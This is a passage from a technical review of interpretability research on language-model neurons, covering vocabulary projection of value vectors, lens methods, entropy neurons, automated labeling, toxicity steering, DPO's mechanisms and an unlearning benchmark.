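Avrahamy and colleagues tracked kurtosis through the training of OLMo 2 7B. It rose sharply early in training and became concentrated in the middle and final layers. At the start of training, the model already had value vectors and an unembedding matrix, but projecting the vectors through the matrix gave much lower kurtosis. The sharply peaked lists therefore result from training, not from the projection itself.

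The low numbers for early layers may partly reflect the choice of matrix. Gerstner and Schütze projected some value vectors from layer 4 of OLMo-7B with the matrix the model uses to look up input tokens. One neuron that activates on "iPhone" had "iPhone" among its top tokens, and another that activates on "Italy" had "Italy" at the bottom of its list. The researchers noticed these neurons because they looked interesting, so the examples don't show how common the effect is.

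### Lists that need context

A list can look meaningless because the reader doesn't know what activates the neuron. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied the OPT models, which use ReLU and have up to 66 billion parameters. They looked for neurons that respond to particular tokens regardless of the preceding text. A neuron qualified if at most five tokens accounted for at least 95 percent of its activations, and if it activated at least 95 percent of the time when one of those tokens occurred.

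The largest model had 5,351 such neurons, about 0.2 percent of its 2.4 million. Most of them responded to variants of a single word. One in layer 5 detects "weather", and its top tokens are "patterns", "conditions", "pattern", "condition" and "proof", each of which can follow "weather". Another detects "title" and promotes "holder", "holders" and "Shot". An annotator who saw only these tokens could easily miss the connection.

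The bottom of the "weather" neuron's list is much easier to interpret, because it includes several spellings of "weather". For over 80 percent of these neurons, the value vector points away from the tokens that activate the neuron. Voita and colleagues suggest that the model is removing information about the current word before predicting the next one.

They also found that many neurons in the first half of the network never activated on more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the largest model, over 70 percent of the neurons were "dead" in this sense. A dead neuron still has a value vector, so it also has a token list, which may be readable. Any count based only on the weights will include these lists, even though they don't describe anything the model does on ordinary text.

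### Labels written by language models

At 8.5 minutes per list, one person would need over five years of nonstop work to annotate a model with 352,256 neurons. Language models can annotate the lists instead. For *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) took 80 neurons from each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 2,560 in all. They gave GPT-4o mini the top and bottom 50 tokens of each neuron's projection and asked it to describe the concept.

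A language model can describe almost any list, so the number of descriptions doesn't measure how many lists are readable. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore tested the descriptions. In one test, a second language model wrote five sentences that matched the description and five that didn't. The description passed if the neuron's average activation was higher on the matching sentences. About 71 percent passed. A meaningless description should pass about half the time, so if each one were either correct or useless, around 42 percent would be correct. Descriptions based on the texts that activate a neuron passed more often, at 86 percent, which is unsurprising because the test is about what activates the neuron. The researchers also amplified the neuron and tested whether the description matched the text the model then wrote.

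Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, set a far stricter standard. They wanted value vectors that clearly encode one specific concept, so that they could test methods for making a model forget it. They searched Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, which have 352,256 value vectors each:

1. They ranked the vectors in each layer by their average score over the whole vocabulary and discarded 30 percent of them.
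2. GPT-4 read the top 200 tokens of each remaining vector and rated from 0 to 1 how strongly they centered on a specialized topic. The prompt told it to be very strict and to exclude common knowledge.
3. The researchers took the vectors that scored above 0.85 and checked them by hand.

This left 130 vectors in Llama 2 (about one in 2,700) and 245 in OLMo (about one in 1,400). A further test, which compared the model's answers before and after damaging each vector, removed 25 of the Llama 2 vectors and 65 of the OLMo vectors.

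The remaining vectors can be very specific. One in Llama 2 has the tokens "Harry, Pot, Hog, Row, Vol, Ministry, Sort, Herm, wand", which are mostly fragments of names and terms from the Harry Potter books. Others are less clear. The tokens for "Netflix" include "streaming", "fli" and "watch", but also "ostream", "library" and "buffer", which would fit computer programming at least as well.

Hong and colleagues don't present their collection as complete, and it probably leaves out many readable lists. They kept only vectors from the middle and upper layers, because the concepts in early layers tended to be general (Italian culture) or grammatical (plural verbs). The 2022 annotators would have counted both kinds. The first step is also questionable because it relies on a vector's average score. Only the differences between scores matter, so the average is a poor guide to whether the vector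 promotes a particular concept. The researchers also report that GPT-4's explanations agreed closely with human judgment, but they had kept only the concepts on which the two agreed.

The concept vectors in Avrahamy and colleagues' comparison came from this collection, and one in ten randomly chosen Llama 2 neurons had a higher kurtosis than the median concept vector. Each layer has 11,008 neurons, so that is about 1,100 per layer, compared with 105 final vectors in the whole model. The screening probably rejected many clear lists, and many sharply peaked lists probably have no specialized topic.

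Automatic labeling also helps with lists that mix languages, which an annotator who reads only English might dismiss as noise. *Flash Interpretability* (2025) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B whose tokens include "dog", "puppy" and words for "dog" in other languages. This list came from one of the vectors the neuron uses to read its input, not from its value vector. The example also came from a search for the word "dog", so it doesn't show how common multilingual lists are. Studies of "multilingual neurons" often measure something other than token lists. Wang and colleagues, for example, sorted neurons by whether they activated on the same text in ten languages. Almost no neuron stayed in the same category for every text, so these categories, unlike token lists, aren't fixed properties of a neuron.

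### Several concepts in one list

Some unclear lists may be mixtures of clear ones. Avrahamy and colleagues developed a method called ROTATE to separate them. It searches for a direction that is close to the value vector and whose projection has high kurtosis. It then masks the tokens that stand out most and searches again, so that the next direction involves other tokens. The researchers repeated this 50 times per vector for 100 random neurons in each of four layers, two in Llama-3.1-8B and two in Gemma-2-2B.

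To check the results, the researchers removed one direction from a value vector. They then had the model turn the rest into words by inserting it into a prompt in which the model repeats whatever it is given. Tokens belonging to the removed direction appeared 87 to 90 percent less often than before. Removing a different direction from the same vector made those tokens 14 to 24 percent more common on average. The concepts therefore seem to be separable, but the test compared only directions within the same neuron, so it doesn't show whether a random vector would separate just as cleanly.

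## When does the token list mislead about what a neuron does?

A neuron can behave quite differently from what a readable token list suggests, and it can matter a great deal even when its list is unreadable. The calculation behind the list assumes that all layers share coordinates, that later layers don't react to the neuron's output, that the final normalization doesn't distort the result, and that the activation is positive. Each assumption fails for some neurons. The list also covers one neuron at a time, while concepts often don't correspond to single neurons.

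### Early layers use different coordinates

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* gives two reasons why decoding early states with the unembedding matrix is misleading. First, decoding a state halfway through the model assumes that the remaining layers add nothing, but the average of their additions may be far from zero, and the final step may depend on that average. Second, the directions that carry information drift from layer to layer, sometimes abruptly. In Pythia 12B, for example, layer 4 makes two entries of the residual stream vary far more than the others.

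The tuned lens corrects for both problems with a "translator" for each layer ℓ, which consists of a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ:

TunedLens_ℓ(h) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ)

The vector approximates what later layers add on average, and the matrix converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final state. To train the translators, the researchers ran text through the unchanged model and adjusted A_ℓ and b_ℓ to bring the decoded predictions as close as possible to the model's own final predictions. They measured closeness by KL divergence, which expresses in bits how much one probability distribution differs from another. Because the target is the model's output and not the correct next word, training doesn't push a translator to learn facts that the model doesn't use. Training starts from the plain logit lens and takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Training a full set of translators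 took under an hour on eight graphics cards.

The correction is large in some models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average predictions differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the average predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which is 75 times the size, differ by only 0.0068 bits. In more than half the layers of OPT-125M and BLOOM, the logit lens's top token was often the input token. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had a much smaller bias and predicted text better at every depth.

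A trained lens could pick up patterns that the model doesn't use, so the researchers also intervened on the model. They searched for the directions that most affected the tuned lens at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, then erased each one from the model's state. Directions with larger effects on the lens also tended to have larger effects on the model (a rank correlation of 0.89). In Pythia 160M, they checked whether the predictions of the lens and the model changed in the same way. The agreement was better in later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. The translators therefore reduce the problem in early layers but don't remove it.

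With the tuned lens, adding mᵢvᵢ to the state changes the translated state by mᵢA_ℓvᵢ because b_ℓ cancels out, so the value vector's corrected scores are E A_ℓ vᵢ. But the researchers tested the lens on complete states, and a translator learns from correlations. If states that contain a "doctor" direction usually contain a "hospital" direction too, the translator may base the prediction on either one. The Jacobian lens avoids this particular problem because it measures how a small change affects the final state.

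Using the input-embedding matrix instead made a few early neurons readable, but it probably doesn't help in general. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried both matrices on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. In Llama-3.1 8B, where the two matrices differ, 14 percent of the labels from the unembedding matrix passed their input test, compared with 12 percent from the input embeddings, a difference well within the margin of error. They pooled all the layers, though, so the input embeddings could still be better in the first few.

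### Direct and total effects

The token list ranks tokens only by a neuron's direct effect, which is the change it makes to the logits if the later layers' outputs stay fixed. Its total effect also includes the changes it causes in those outputs. In the earlier toy model, a later neuron overcorrects, so the first neuron's direct effect on the logit of "up" is +6 but its total effect is −4.

A neuron with a small activation mᵢ changes the logits directly by mᵢEvᵢ and in total by approximately mᵢEJvᵢ, where the matrix J describes how a small change at the neuron's layer alters the final state. J depends on the rest of the text because later attention heads and neurons respond differently in different contexts. The ranking of tokens by total effect can therefore differ for every input, while the neuron's token list stays the same.

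Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how much these effects vary across contexts. They studied SAE features after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, about halfway through the model. They removed each feature in many contexts where it was active and recorded how every logit changed. If a fixed token list were enough to describe a feature's effect, the changes for that feature would all point in the same direction and differ only in size. This rarely happened in any of the three kinds of SAE they tested.

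The pattern depended on the task. Features that were active when the model copied random words or applied made-up rules from the prompt had mostly scattered effects. This makes sense, because a component that helps with copying should promote whichever word the prompt calls for. Features that stored facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects, but these usually still spanned several directions. Hoang and colleagues studied SAE features rather than neurons, but a value vector is also a fixed direction that later layers process, so the same thing probably happens to neurons in the middle of a network. It should happen less to neurons in the last few layers, because few layers come after them.

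*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) applies a similar comparison to "function vectors", which researchers extract from a model's activations on a task and add to the stream to make the model perform that task. It projects each function vector onto the vocabulary and counts how many of the top 50 tokens are correct answers. As the title suggests, a vector can steer a model without having the answers in its token list. To check whether mismatched coordinates were hiding the answers, the researchers repeated the analysis with a restricted tuned lens, which can rescale and shift each entry of the state but not mix entries.

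Gur-Arieh and colleagues measure a neuron's total effect on the logits, including its effect through later layers, with a method they call TokenChange. They run 32 short random prompts through the model, clamp the neuron to a chosen activation, run the prompts again and list the tokens whose logits changed most on average. This requires a separate run for each neuron, and the average can still hide effects that differ between contexts. The method also can't describe neurons whose role has no vocabulary equivalent, such as tracking a token's position in the text.

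### Neurons that work through the final normalization

Some neurons in the last layer have long value vectors but hardly affect the relative scores of tokens. Training usually penalizes large weights, so a long vector that did nothing should have shrunk. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) shows that these "entropy neurons" change how confident the model is rather than which tokens it favors. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the vocabulary.

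Entropy neurons write almost entirely into directions of the residual stream that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. In the smallest GPT-2, these are roughly the last dozen of 768 directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix scales them. Writing into them has little direct effect on the logits but increases the norm of the final state. The final normalization then divides the whole state by a larger number, which shrinks all the logits together.

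Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, so their probabilities are 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 percent. If an entropy neuron doubles the standard deviation of the final state, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 percent. The tokens stay in the same order, but the top one is much less probable.

To confirm this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed. They repeated this with the divisor in the final normalization held at its original value, which isolates the neuron's direct effect. The two measurements were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons but differed substantially for six entropy neurons, where the direct effect was sometimes only a small fraction of the total. The researchers found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

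One of these neurons in the smallest GPT-2 is especially active on repeated text, where the model can often predict the next token with great confidence. The researchers gave the model 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. During the copy, they capped the neuron's activation at its average on the original. This reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70 percent. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly worsens correct predictions but makes confident mistakes less severe. In one example, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron lowered its confidence.

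A token list can't reveal any of this, because sorting nearly equal scores still produces a top 30, and the tokens alone don't show how little the scores differ. Kurtosis doesn't help either, because it measures the shape of the score distribution, not its overall spread. Entropy neurons do stand out when one checks both the length of the value vector and the variance of its scores. Stolfo and colleagues also calculate what fraction of a value vector's length lies in directions that the unembedding matrix ignores. In the last layer of the smallest GPT-2, the neurons with the largest fractions had the strongest effects through normalization.

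The same researchers found "token frequency neurons", which do change the token scores directly, raising or lowering each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. One such neuron in Pythia 410M promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. This brings the model's predictions closer to the overall token frequencies, because the model tends to predict common tokens more often than they occur. The neuron's token list would probably look like a jumble of rare tokens, which a reader would dismiss as noise. Some of the value vectors that Geva and colleagues found promoting rare or common words may be of this kind.

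### Negative activations

In gated layers, a neuron's activation may be negative most of the time. The neuron then usually suppresses its top tokens, so it is wrong to label it as promoting them.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues partly avoid the problem by showing the labeling model both ends of the list. The resulting label may cover the right concept, but it doesn't indicate which end applies to a particular text. Avrahamy and colleagues write two descriptions per neuron, one for positive activations and one for negative. To do this, they sort the concepts in one of the neuron's two reading vectors by whether each concept makes the activation positive or negative. The other reading vector mostly controls whether the neuron is active at all. This method did best of the four they tried for combining a neuron's concepts into a description.

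Even a positive activation can suppress a neuron's top tokens relative to the neuron's usual effect. Suppose a neuron's average activation is 0.5 and it drops to 0.1 on a particular sentence. The model still adds the value vector, but less of it than usual, so the top tokens are less likely than they would be at the neuron's average activation. Setting the activation to zero would make the neuron look like a weak promoter on this sentence, and setting it to its average would make it look like a suppressor. Both results are correct because they measure the neuron's effect against different baselines.

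### Mixed and scattered concepts

Because its value vector is fixed, a polysemantic neuron may promote tokens unrelated to the input that activated it. For example, if its token list mixes academic citations with Korean words, the neuron promotes both when it activates on an English bibliography. Other neurons presumably cancel its effect on the Korean words.

The ROTATE method of Avrahamy and colleagues separates such mixtures, including those in reading vectors. The researchers removed one concept's direction from a reading vector and checked the texts that had strongly activated the neuron. The activation fell to nearly zero on texts that matched the removed concept and hardly changed on the others. This is good evidence that one neuron can have several separate triggers.

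Reading further down the list does not solve this problem. As a baseline on Gemma-2, the researchers repeatedly took the top tokens of the plain projection and masked them to get the next group. These groups described the neuron no better than chance.

Conversely, several neurons can jointly promote a token that isn't at the top of any of their lists. Suppose one neuron gives "tea" a score of 3, "drink" 2 and "coffee" 0, while another gives "coffee" 3, "drink" 2 and "tea" 0. If both have an activation of 1, their scores add up to 4 for "drink" and 3 for each of the others. A search for neurons with "drink" at the top would miss both. This is presumably one reason Geva and colleagues often found that a layer's top word was not the top word of any of its value vectors.

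Studies of specific behaviors therefore often start with large groups of neurons. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) estimates how much each neuron contributes to the change in a model's answer when a negation is added to the prompt, then selects the top 256 neurons by this estimate rather than by their token lists. Because the estimate is approximate, the paper then tests the group by running the model on the negated prompt with these neurons' activations replaced by those from the original prompt.

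### Does the label predict what the neuron does?

A natural way to check a token list is to write a label from it and see whether the label predicts the neuron's behavior. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested labels in two ways. Their input test checks whether text that fits the label activates the neuron, and their output test checks whether the label matches what the model writes when someone amplifies the neuron.

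For the output test, the researchers clamped the neuron and had the model continue three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", for up to 25 tokens. They used four clamping values per prompt, producing 12 texts. They then produced 12 more texts for each of two random neurons. A language model read the label and all three sets and had to pick the set that matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

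The table gives the pass rates for 2,560 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Source of the label | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that activate the neuron | 85.6% | 36.9% |
| The same, with the best of several candidate labels | 89.8% | 39.0% |
| Token list | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| Measured changes in logits (TokenChange) | 74.0% | 43.8% |
| The labels from activating texts, token list and TokenChange, joined together | 84.9% | 44.6% |
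| Guessing | about 50% | 33.3% |

The standard labels, which are based on activating texts, give almost no information about a neuron's output. Labels based on token lists do better, which supports using them to choose neurons for steering. But they identified the right texts 45.8 percent of the time, not far above the 33.3 percent expected by chance. If every label either identified the right texts or was no better than guessing, only about 19 percent of the token-list labels and about 5 percent of the standard ones would be informative.

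TokenChange did no better than the token list on the output test, even though it measures the total effect. Perhaps averaging over random prompts loses effects that depend on context. Or the main difficulty may be that one neuron makes only a small change, so the resulting texts are hard to tell apart.

Some aspects of the test probably made the token lists look worse than they are. Two of the four clamping values were negative, so half the texts were generated with the model pushed towards tokens at the bottom of the list. The results also average over all layers, and the labels from token lists became more accurate with depth. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the output test fairly noisy. They chose clamping values that changed the next-token predictions by a fixed, moderate amount, because stronger clamping made the text degenerate.

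The paper's main recommendation is to combine the three sources, which gives a label that does well on both tests. For neurons, the benefit is that one label covers both tests. It did about as well on the output test as the token list alone, but scored about five points lower on the input test than the best labels from activating texts. Combining helped more with SAE features. For features in Gemma-2's residual stream, the pass rate on the output test rose from 56.5 percent with the token list alone to 66.9 percent when the researchers joined the three separate labels.

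A label for what activates a feature and a label for how it affects the output can both be right and still differ. For example, one feature is active on text about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, the two labels suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone. The researchers compared the two kinds of label for 100 SAE features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The labels were similar in 41 percent of cases and described complementary aspects in 23 percent. In another 23 percent, the token list gave a more general version of the same concept. The remaining 13 percent had no clear relation.

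Separating a neuron's concepts first can also produce better descriptions of the whole neuron. Avrahamy and colleagues compared their ROTATE descriptions with optimized labels from activating texts on 150 Llama neurons. A language model judged which description better explained why a given text activated the neuron. On texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, ROTATE won 63 to 69 percent of the comparisons. Labels based on the strongest examples were weakest in this range, so a label that fits a neuron's top texts may not fit its typical behavior. These comparisons concern what activates a neuron, and ROTATE used only the reading vectors for them, so they don't show that the value vector's token list predicts output.

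Avrahamy and colleagues ran a causal test on value vectors, but it relied on a prompt that makes the model repeat what it is given. The test therefore doesn't show that the neuron promotes the concept in ordinary text, where the vector is added in small amounts alongside thousands of others.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) also found that a direction that reveals information in a model's internal states may not control its output. The study tried to detect whether the language model Minerva-7B had the true answer in its internal states. The Jacobian lens succeeded in 25 of 29 cases and the logit lens in 21, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.125). The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the internal states. Removing the direction it relied on changed the model's output in only 3 cases, no more than a control with an unrelated token.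 The directions tied to words were more useful for changing the output, which is mildly encouraging for vocabulary projection, though the Jacobian lens had no clear advantage over the logit lens here. However, the study concerns complete states, and single value vectors have much smaller effects.

### Checks for a single neuron

Anyone who wants to rely on a neuron's label can test it in an afternoon on an open model. These checks go from cheap to expensive:

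1. **Record the activations.** Run a few hundred thousand tokens of varied text through the model and note the neuron's average activation, how often it is negative and how often it is far from average. If it is mostly negative, read the bottom of the list. If it never activates, the list describes nothing the model does on such text.
2. **Look at the scores as well as the tokens.** Compare the spread of the scores and the length of the value vector with those of other neurons in the layer. A long vector with nearly equal scores suggests an entropy neuron. If the top tokens are just very rare or very common ones, check whether the scores follow token frequency.
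3. **Project the vector again with a tuned lens or Jacobian lens.** This matters most in the first half of the network. If the concept disappears, don't use the label without a causal test.
4. **Read texts from the middle of the activation range.** The 20 strongest examples often share a topic by virtue of being extreme. Texts ranked in the hundreds are more likely to reveal other triggers.
5. **Change the activation and measure a specific prediction.** Choose prompts on which the neuron is active, a token c that the label says it promotes and a plausible alternative w. Then replace the activation and see how the margin, logit(c) − logit(w), changes.

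The last check requires a careful choice of replacement for the original activation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) uses four replacements: zero, the neuron's average, its activation on another prompt, and its activation on a specially chosen prompt. Zero is the easiest, but the neuron may seldom take that value. The average is a sensible default. A specially chosen prompt is best for testing a narrow claim. For example, to test a "France" label, one could use the activation from an otherwise identical prompt about Japan. The paper changes the neuron only at the last token of the prompt, so the result doesn't include effects from earlier positions.

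It helps to work out beforehand how large a change the token list implies. If the neuron's activation goes from mᵢ to the average m̄, the direct effect on the margin is

(m̄ − mᵢ) (e_c − e_w)·vᵢ / s

where s is the standard deviation of the final state, and E already includes the learned weights of the normalization. Suppose the activation is 3, the average is 0.5, the token scores differ by 0.8 and s is 4. The margin should then fall by 0.5. If it falls by 2, the neuron works mostly through later layers or through the normalization, and the list explains only a quarter of its effect on that prediction. If it rises, the label has the direction wrong for that prompt. Repeating the test on 20 or 30 prompts shows whether the effect is consistent, and repeating it with a few random neurons from the same layer shows how large a change to expect by chance.

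## Can changing value vectors steer what a language model writes?

Changing a few value vectors, or the activations that multiply them, can noticeably shift what a language model writes. In the best-known case, researchers switched on ten neurons in GPT-2 and nearly halved how often it wrote toxic text. Token lists are a quick way to find such neurons, but methods that also measure each neuron's effect find better ones. Some behavior depends on so many neurons that no small set accounts for much of it.

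### Three ways to intervene

A neuron adds mᵢvᵢ to the residual stream, so one can change its contribution through the activation mᵢ or through the value vector vᵢ. There are three common ways to do this:

- Clamping replaces the activation with a chosen number β, which changes the neuron's contribution by (β − mᵢ)vᵢ. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) applies clamping to a robot navigation model, leaving the weights and all other activations as they were.
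- Scaling multiplies the activation by a number λ, which changes the contribution by (λ − 1)mᵢvᵢ.
- Editing replaces the stored value vector with a new one, v′ᵢ, which changes the contribution by mᵢ(v′ᵢ − vᵢ).

The table shows how much each of these directly changes the logit of "up" when applied to the "upward" neuron from the earlier worked example. That neuron gives "up" a score of 3.

| Original activation | Clamp to 2 | Double the activation | Set the stored vector to zero |
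|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +4.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| −1 | +9 | −3 | +3 |

Clamping a neuron has the same effect as deleting it and adding the constant vector βvᵢ at every position, so it pushes towards the same tokens whatever the text is about. Scaling only strengthens or weakens the neuron's existing effect. It changes nothing where the neuron is inactive, and doubling a negative activation pushes the model further away from the tokens at the top of the list.

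Editing the stored vector also affects the output only where the neuron is active, but the edit is permanent. Anyone who loads the edited weights gets the changed model, while clamping and scaling normally require extra code whenever the model runs. Scaling can be made permanent too, since multiplying the stored vector by λ has the same effect as multiplying the activation by λ.

Some researchers add or subtract a neuron's value vector elsewhere in the residual stream without changing the neuron. This tests whether the vector's direction affects what the model writes, but not what the neuron does.

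### Ten neurons against toxic text

In 2022, Geva and colleagues reasoned that if feed-forward layers work mainly by promoting tokens, then activating harmless concepts should make toxic ones less likely to appear. In a search that took less than five minutes, they looked for words such as "safe" and "peace" in the token lists of the 24-layer GPT-2. They picked ten value vectors with coherent lists, all from layers 14 to 23. One list begins "peaceful, stable, healthy, calm, trustworthy", and another consists mostly of spellings of "should", "must" and "ought".

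The researchers clamped all ten activations to 3, which is high for this model. They then had GPT-2 write 20-token continuations of 1,225 prompts that tend to produce extremely toxic text. Perspective API, an automated tool, scored each continuation for toxicity, and scores above 0.5 counted as toxic.

They also measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts ordinary text (lower is better). A perplexity of 21.7 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 21.7 equally likely tokens.

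| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged GPT-2 | 58.5% | 21.7 |
| Ten hand-picked value vectors | 30.8% | 25.3 |
| Ten vectors chosen by toxicity score | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing | 37.2% | 23.9 |
| Word filter | 46.9% | not reported |

Self-debiasing adds text to the prompt that encourages toxic language, measures which tokens become more likely, and makes those tokens less likely in the real continuation. The word filter bans a list of words. The hand-picked vectors reduced toxicity more than either method, and cut threats from 16.4 to 6.0 percent, but they also raised perplexity the most. For each point of added perplexity, self-debiasing removed 9.7 percentage points of toxic text and the hand-picked vectors removed 7.7.

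For the comparison in the third row of the table, Geva and colleagues had Perspective score each token list as if it were a text, then drew ten vectors at random from those whose lists had very low toxicity. Most token lists have nothing to do with toxicity, so this was probably close to picking vectors at random. Clamping these ten raised perplexity more than half as much as clamping the hand-picked vectors did, but removed only about a fifth as much toxic text. The reduction from the hand-picked vectors therefore seems to come mainly from what their token lists contain, not from disturbing the model.

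Still, an automated grader is sensitive to wording, so a model that uses "thank" and "respect" more often tends to score better even if it has stopped responding sensibly to the prompt. Neither measurement in the table would detect that. Geva and colleagues warned against using the method in practice without further work. GPT-2 is also long obsolete, so the experiment is best seen as an early demonstration that token lists can guide an intervention.

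### What preference training does to toxic neurons

Developers usually reduce toxic output by further training rather than by clamping. One popular method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a model on pairs of continuations to make the preferred one in each pair more likely and the other less likely. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied what DPO does to value vectors that promote toxic words.

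To find these vectors in the 24-layer GPT-2, they trained a linear probe to tell toxic comments from harmless ones using the model's last-layer states. The probe was right 94 percent of the time. They then selected the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe and interpreted them by projecting them onto the vocabulary. Several of the resulting token lists consisted of swear words. Others were more specific, such as "delusional, hypocritical, arrogant, nonsense" and "disgrace, shameful, coward, unacceptable".

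Subtracting one of these vectors from the residual stream at the last layer reduced the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, while DPO reduced it to 0.208. The researchers scaled the subtraction so that perplexity rose about as much as it did under DPO. With the prompt "Holy", GPT-2's most likely next word was a swear word before the subtraction and "Cow" after it.

DPO left the toxic value vectors almost unchanged. Every set of weights in the trained model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original. But many tiny weight changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the residual stream, which then lined up less well with the toxic neurons' keys, so those neurons activated less strongly.

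This seriously limits the use of token lists to check the results of training, because the lists would look almost the same before and after DPO even though the model behaves very differently. It also fits the earlier result that the changes in GPT-2's value vectors during training on film reviews did not produce readable lists.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, agreed that the toxic neurons become less active but found that this explains only a small part of DPO's effect. In the original model, they set the toxic neurons' activations to their average values in the DPO-trained model and changed nothing else. If avoiding these neurons were the main mechanism, this should have reproduced most of the drop in toxicity. They tested two sets of neurons, those with at least one toxic word among their top ten tokens and the 256 closest to a toxicity probe.

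| Model | Neurons with a toxic word in the list | Share of DPO's effect | Share for the 256 closest to the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 59 | 19.7% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3 | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 14 | 0.6% | 16.5% |

The original account therefore fits GPT-2, the model Lee and colleagues studied, better than the newer models. These neurons may still be useful for steering despite the low percentages, because the test changed their activations only as much as DPO had, and clamping could change them much more.

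The rest of DPO's effect came from small shifts in neurons throughout the network. Slightly more than half of all neurons moved the model away from the toxic direction, and the others moved it closer. Many of the helpful neurons have value vectors that point away from toxicity, with swear words at the bottom of their word lists.

Yang and colleagues then imitated this pattern without any training. They selected the 55 percent of neurons whose value vectors were most closely aligned with the probe, in either direction. They reduced a neuron's activation by 1 percent where it was pushing towards toxicity and increased it by 1 percent where it was pushing away. In Mistral-7B, this reduced the toxicity score from 0.507 to 0.125, compared with 0.191 for DPO. In Llama-3.1-8B, it matched DPO at 0.241. However, it reduced quality more than DPO did. In Llama, the F1 score, which measures the overlap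 between the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences and the real ones, fell from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 for DPO.

A second version needed no probe. The researchers averaged the embeddings of five swear words and subtracted the average for "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome" to get a direction. GPT-2 and Gemma-2 use the same matrix for input and output tokens, so comparing their value vectors with this direction is like Dar and colleagues' topic search, but with the friendly words' scores subtracted. With 60 percent of the neurons, this version beat DPO in Gemma and Mistral and came close in the other two models. The token scores were therefore useful even for neurons whose token lists don't look toxic.

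### Damaging the vector for one concept

Toxicity is a broad property of text, so it isn't surprising that many neurons affect it. Knowledge of one book series or company might be easier to locate. Hong and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B by editing vectors that each seemed to encode a single concept, such as Harry Potter. They had found these candidates in their strict search of the token lists.

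For each concept, GPT-4 wrote ten questions, such as who Harry Potter's best friends are. The researchers added random noise to the candidate value vector and left all other weights unchanged. They compared the model's answers before and after, for this concept and for five others. A vector passed if the answers about its own concept changed substantially and the answers about the other five stayed similar. About three-quarters of the candidates passed.

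This is some of the best evidence that a token list can identify what a neuron does. But the candidates had to pass a very selective screening, and the final ones all come from layers 12 to 27 of 32 in Llama and 8 to 28 of 32 in OLMo.

Hong and colleagues built a benchmark from the vectors that passed, to test unlearning methods, which are meant to make a model forget something. Most earlier tests only checked whether the model still answered questions about the topic. The new benchmark also checks whether the concept's value vector has changed. The table shows some of the results for Llama. The first column compares the token lists from before and after unlearning by dividing the number of tokens they share by the number of distinct tokens in the two lists combined. The other two columns use BLEU, a measure of text overlap, to compare the answers after unlearning with the original model's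 answers. A BLEU score of 1 means the answers are identical.

| Method | Token list overlap | Questions about the concept | Questions about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| DPO | 0.983 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| MEMIT | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Noise in one value vector | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

Here, gradient difference and DPO both retrain the model to stop it producing the unwanted information. They changed the answers a great deal but barely changed the value vector, just as DPO had barely changed the toxic vectors in GPT-2. They also changed the answers to unrelated questions. MEMIT, which edits the feed-forward weights in four layers, changed the vector more. Adding noise to a single vector was far more selective than any of these methods, but much of the information about the concept remained in the model. Hong and colleagues acknowledge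 that other weights probably store it.

The result in the last row is inflated because the benchmark contains only vectors that had already passed a test for this kind of selective effect. The result shows that such vectors exist, but it doesn't show that most concepts have one.

The researchers also measured the vectors' activations on questions about ten concepts. The matching vector's average activation was 2.50 in the original Llama, 2.14 after gradient difference and 1.42 after DPO. Prompts designed to get around safeguards usually raised the activation again, which suggests that the retrained models were suppressing the knowledge rather than losing it. Damaging the vectors made these prompts less effective. In Llama, the damage could reduce the BLEU score on the target concept to 0.05 or less while scores on the other concepts stayed between 0.7 and 0.8. But these ten concepts had particularly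 clear vectors.

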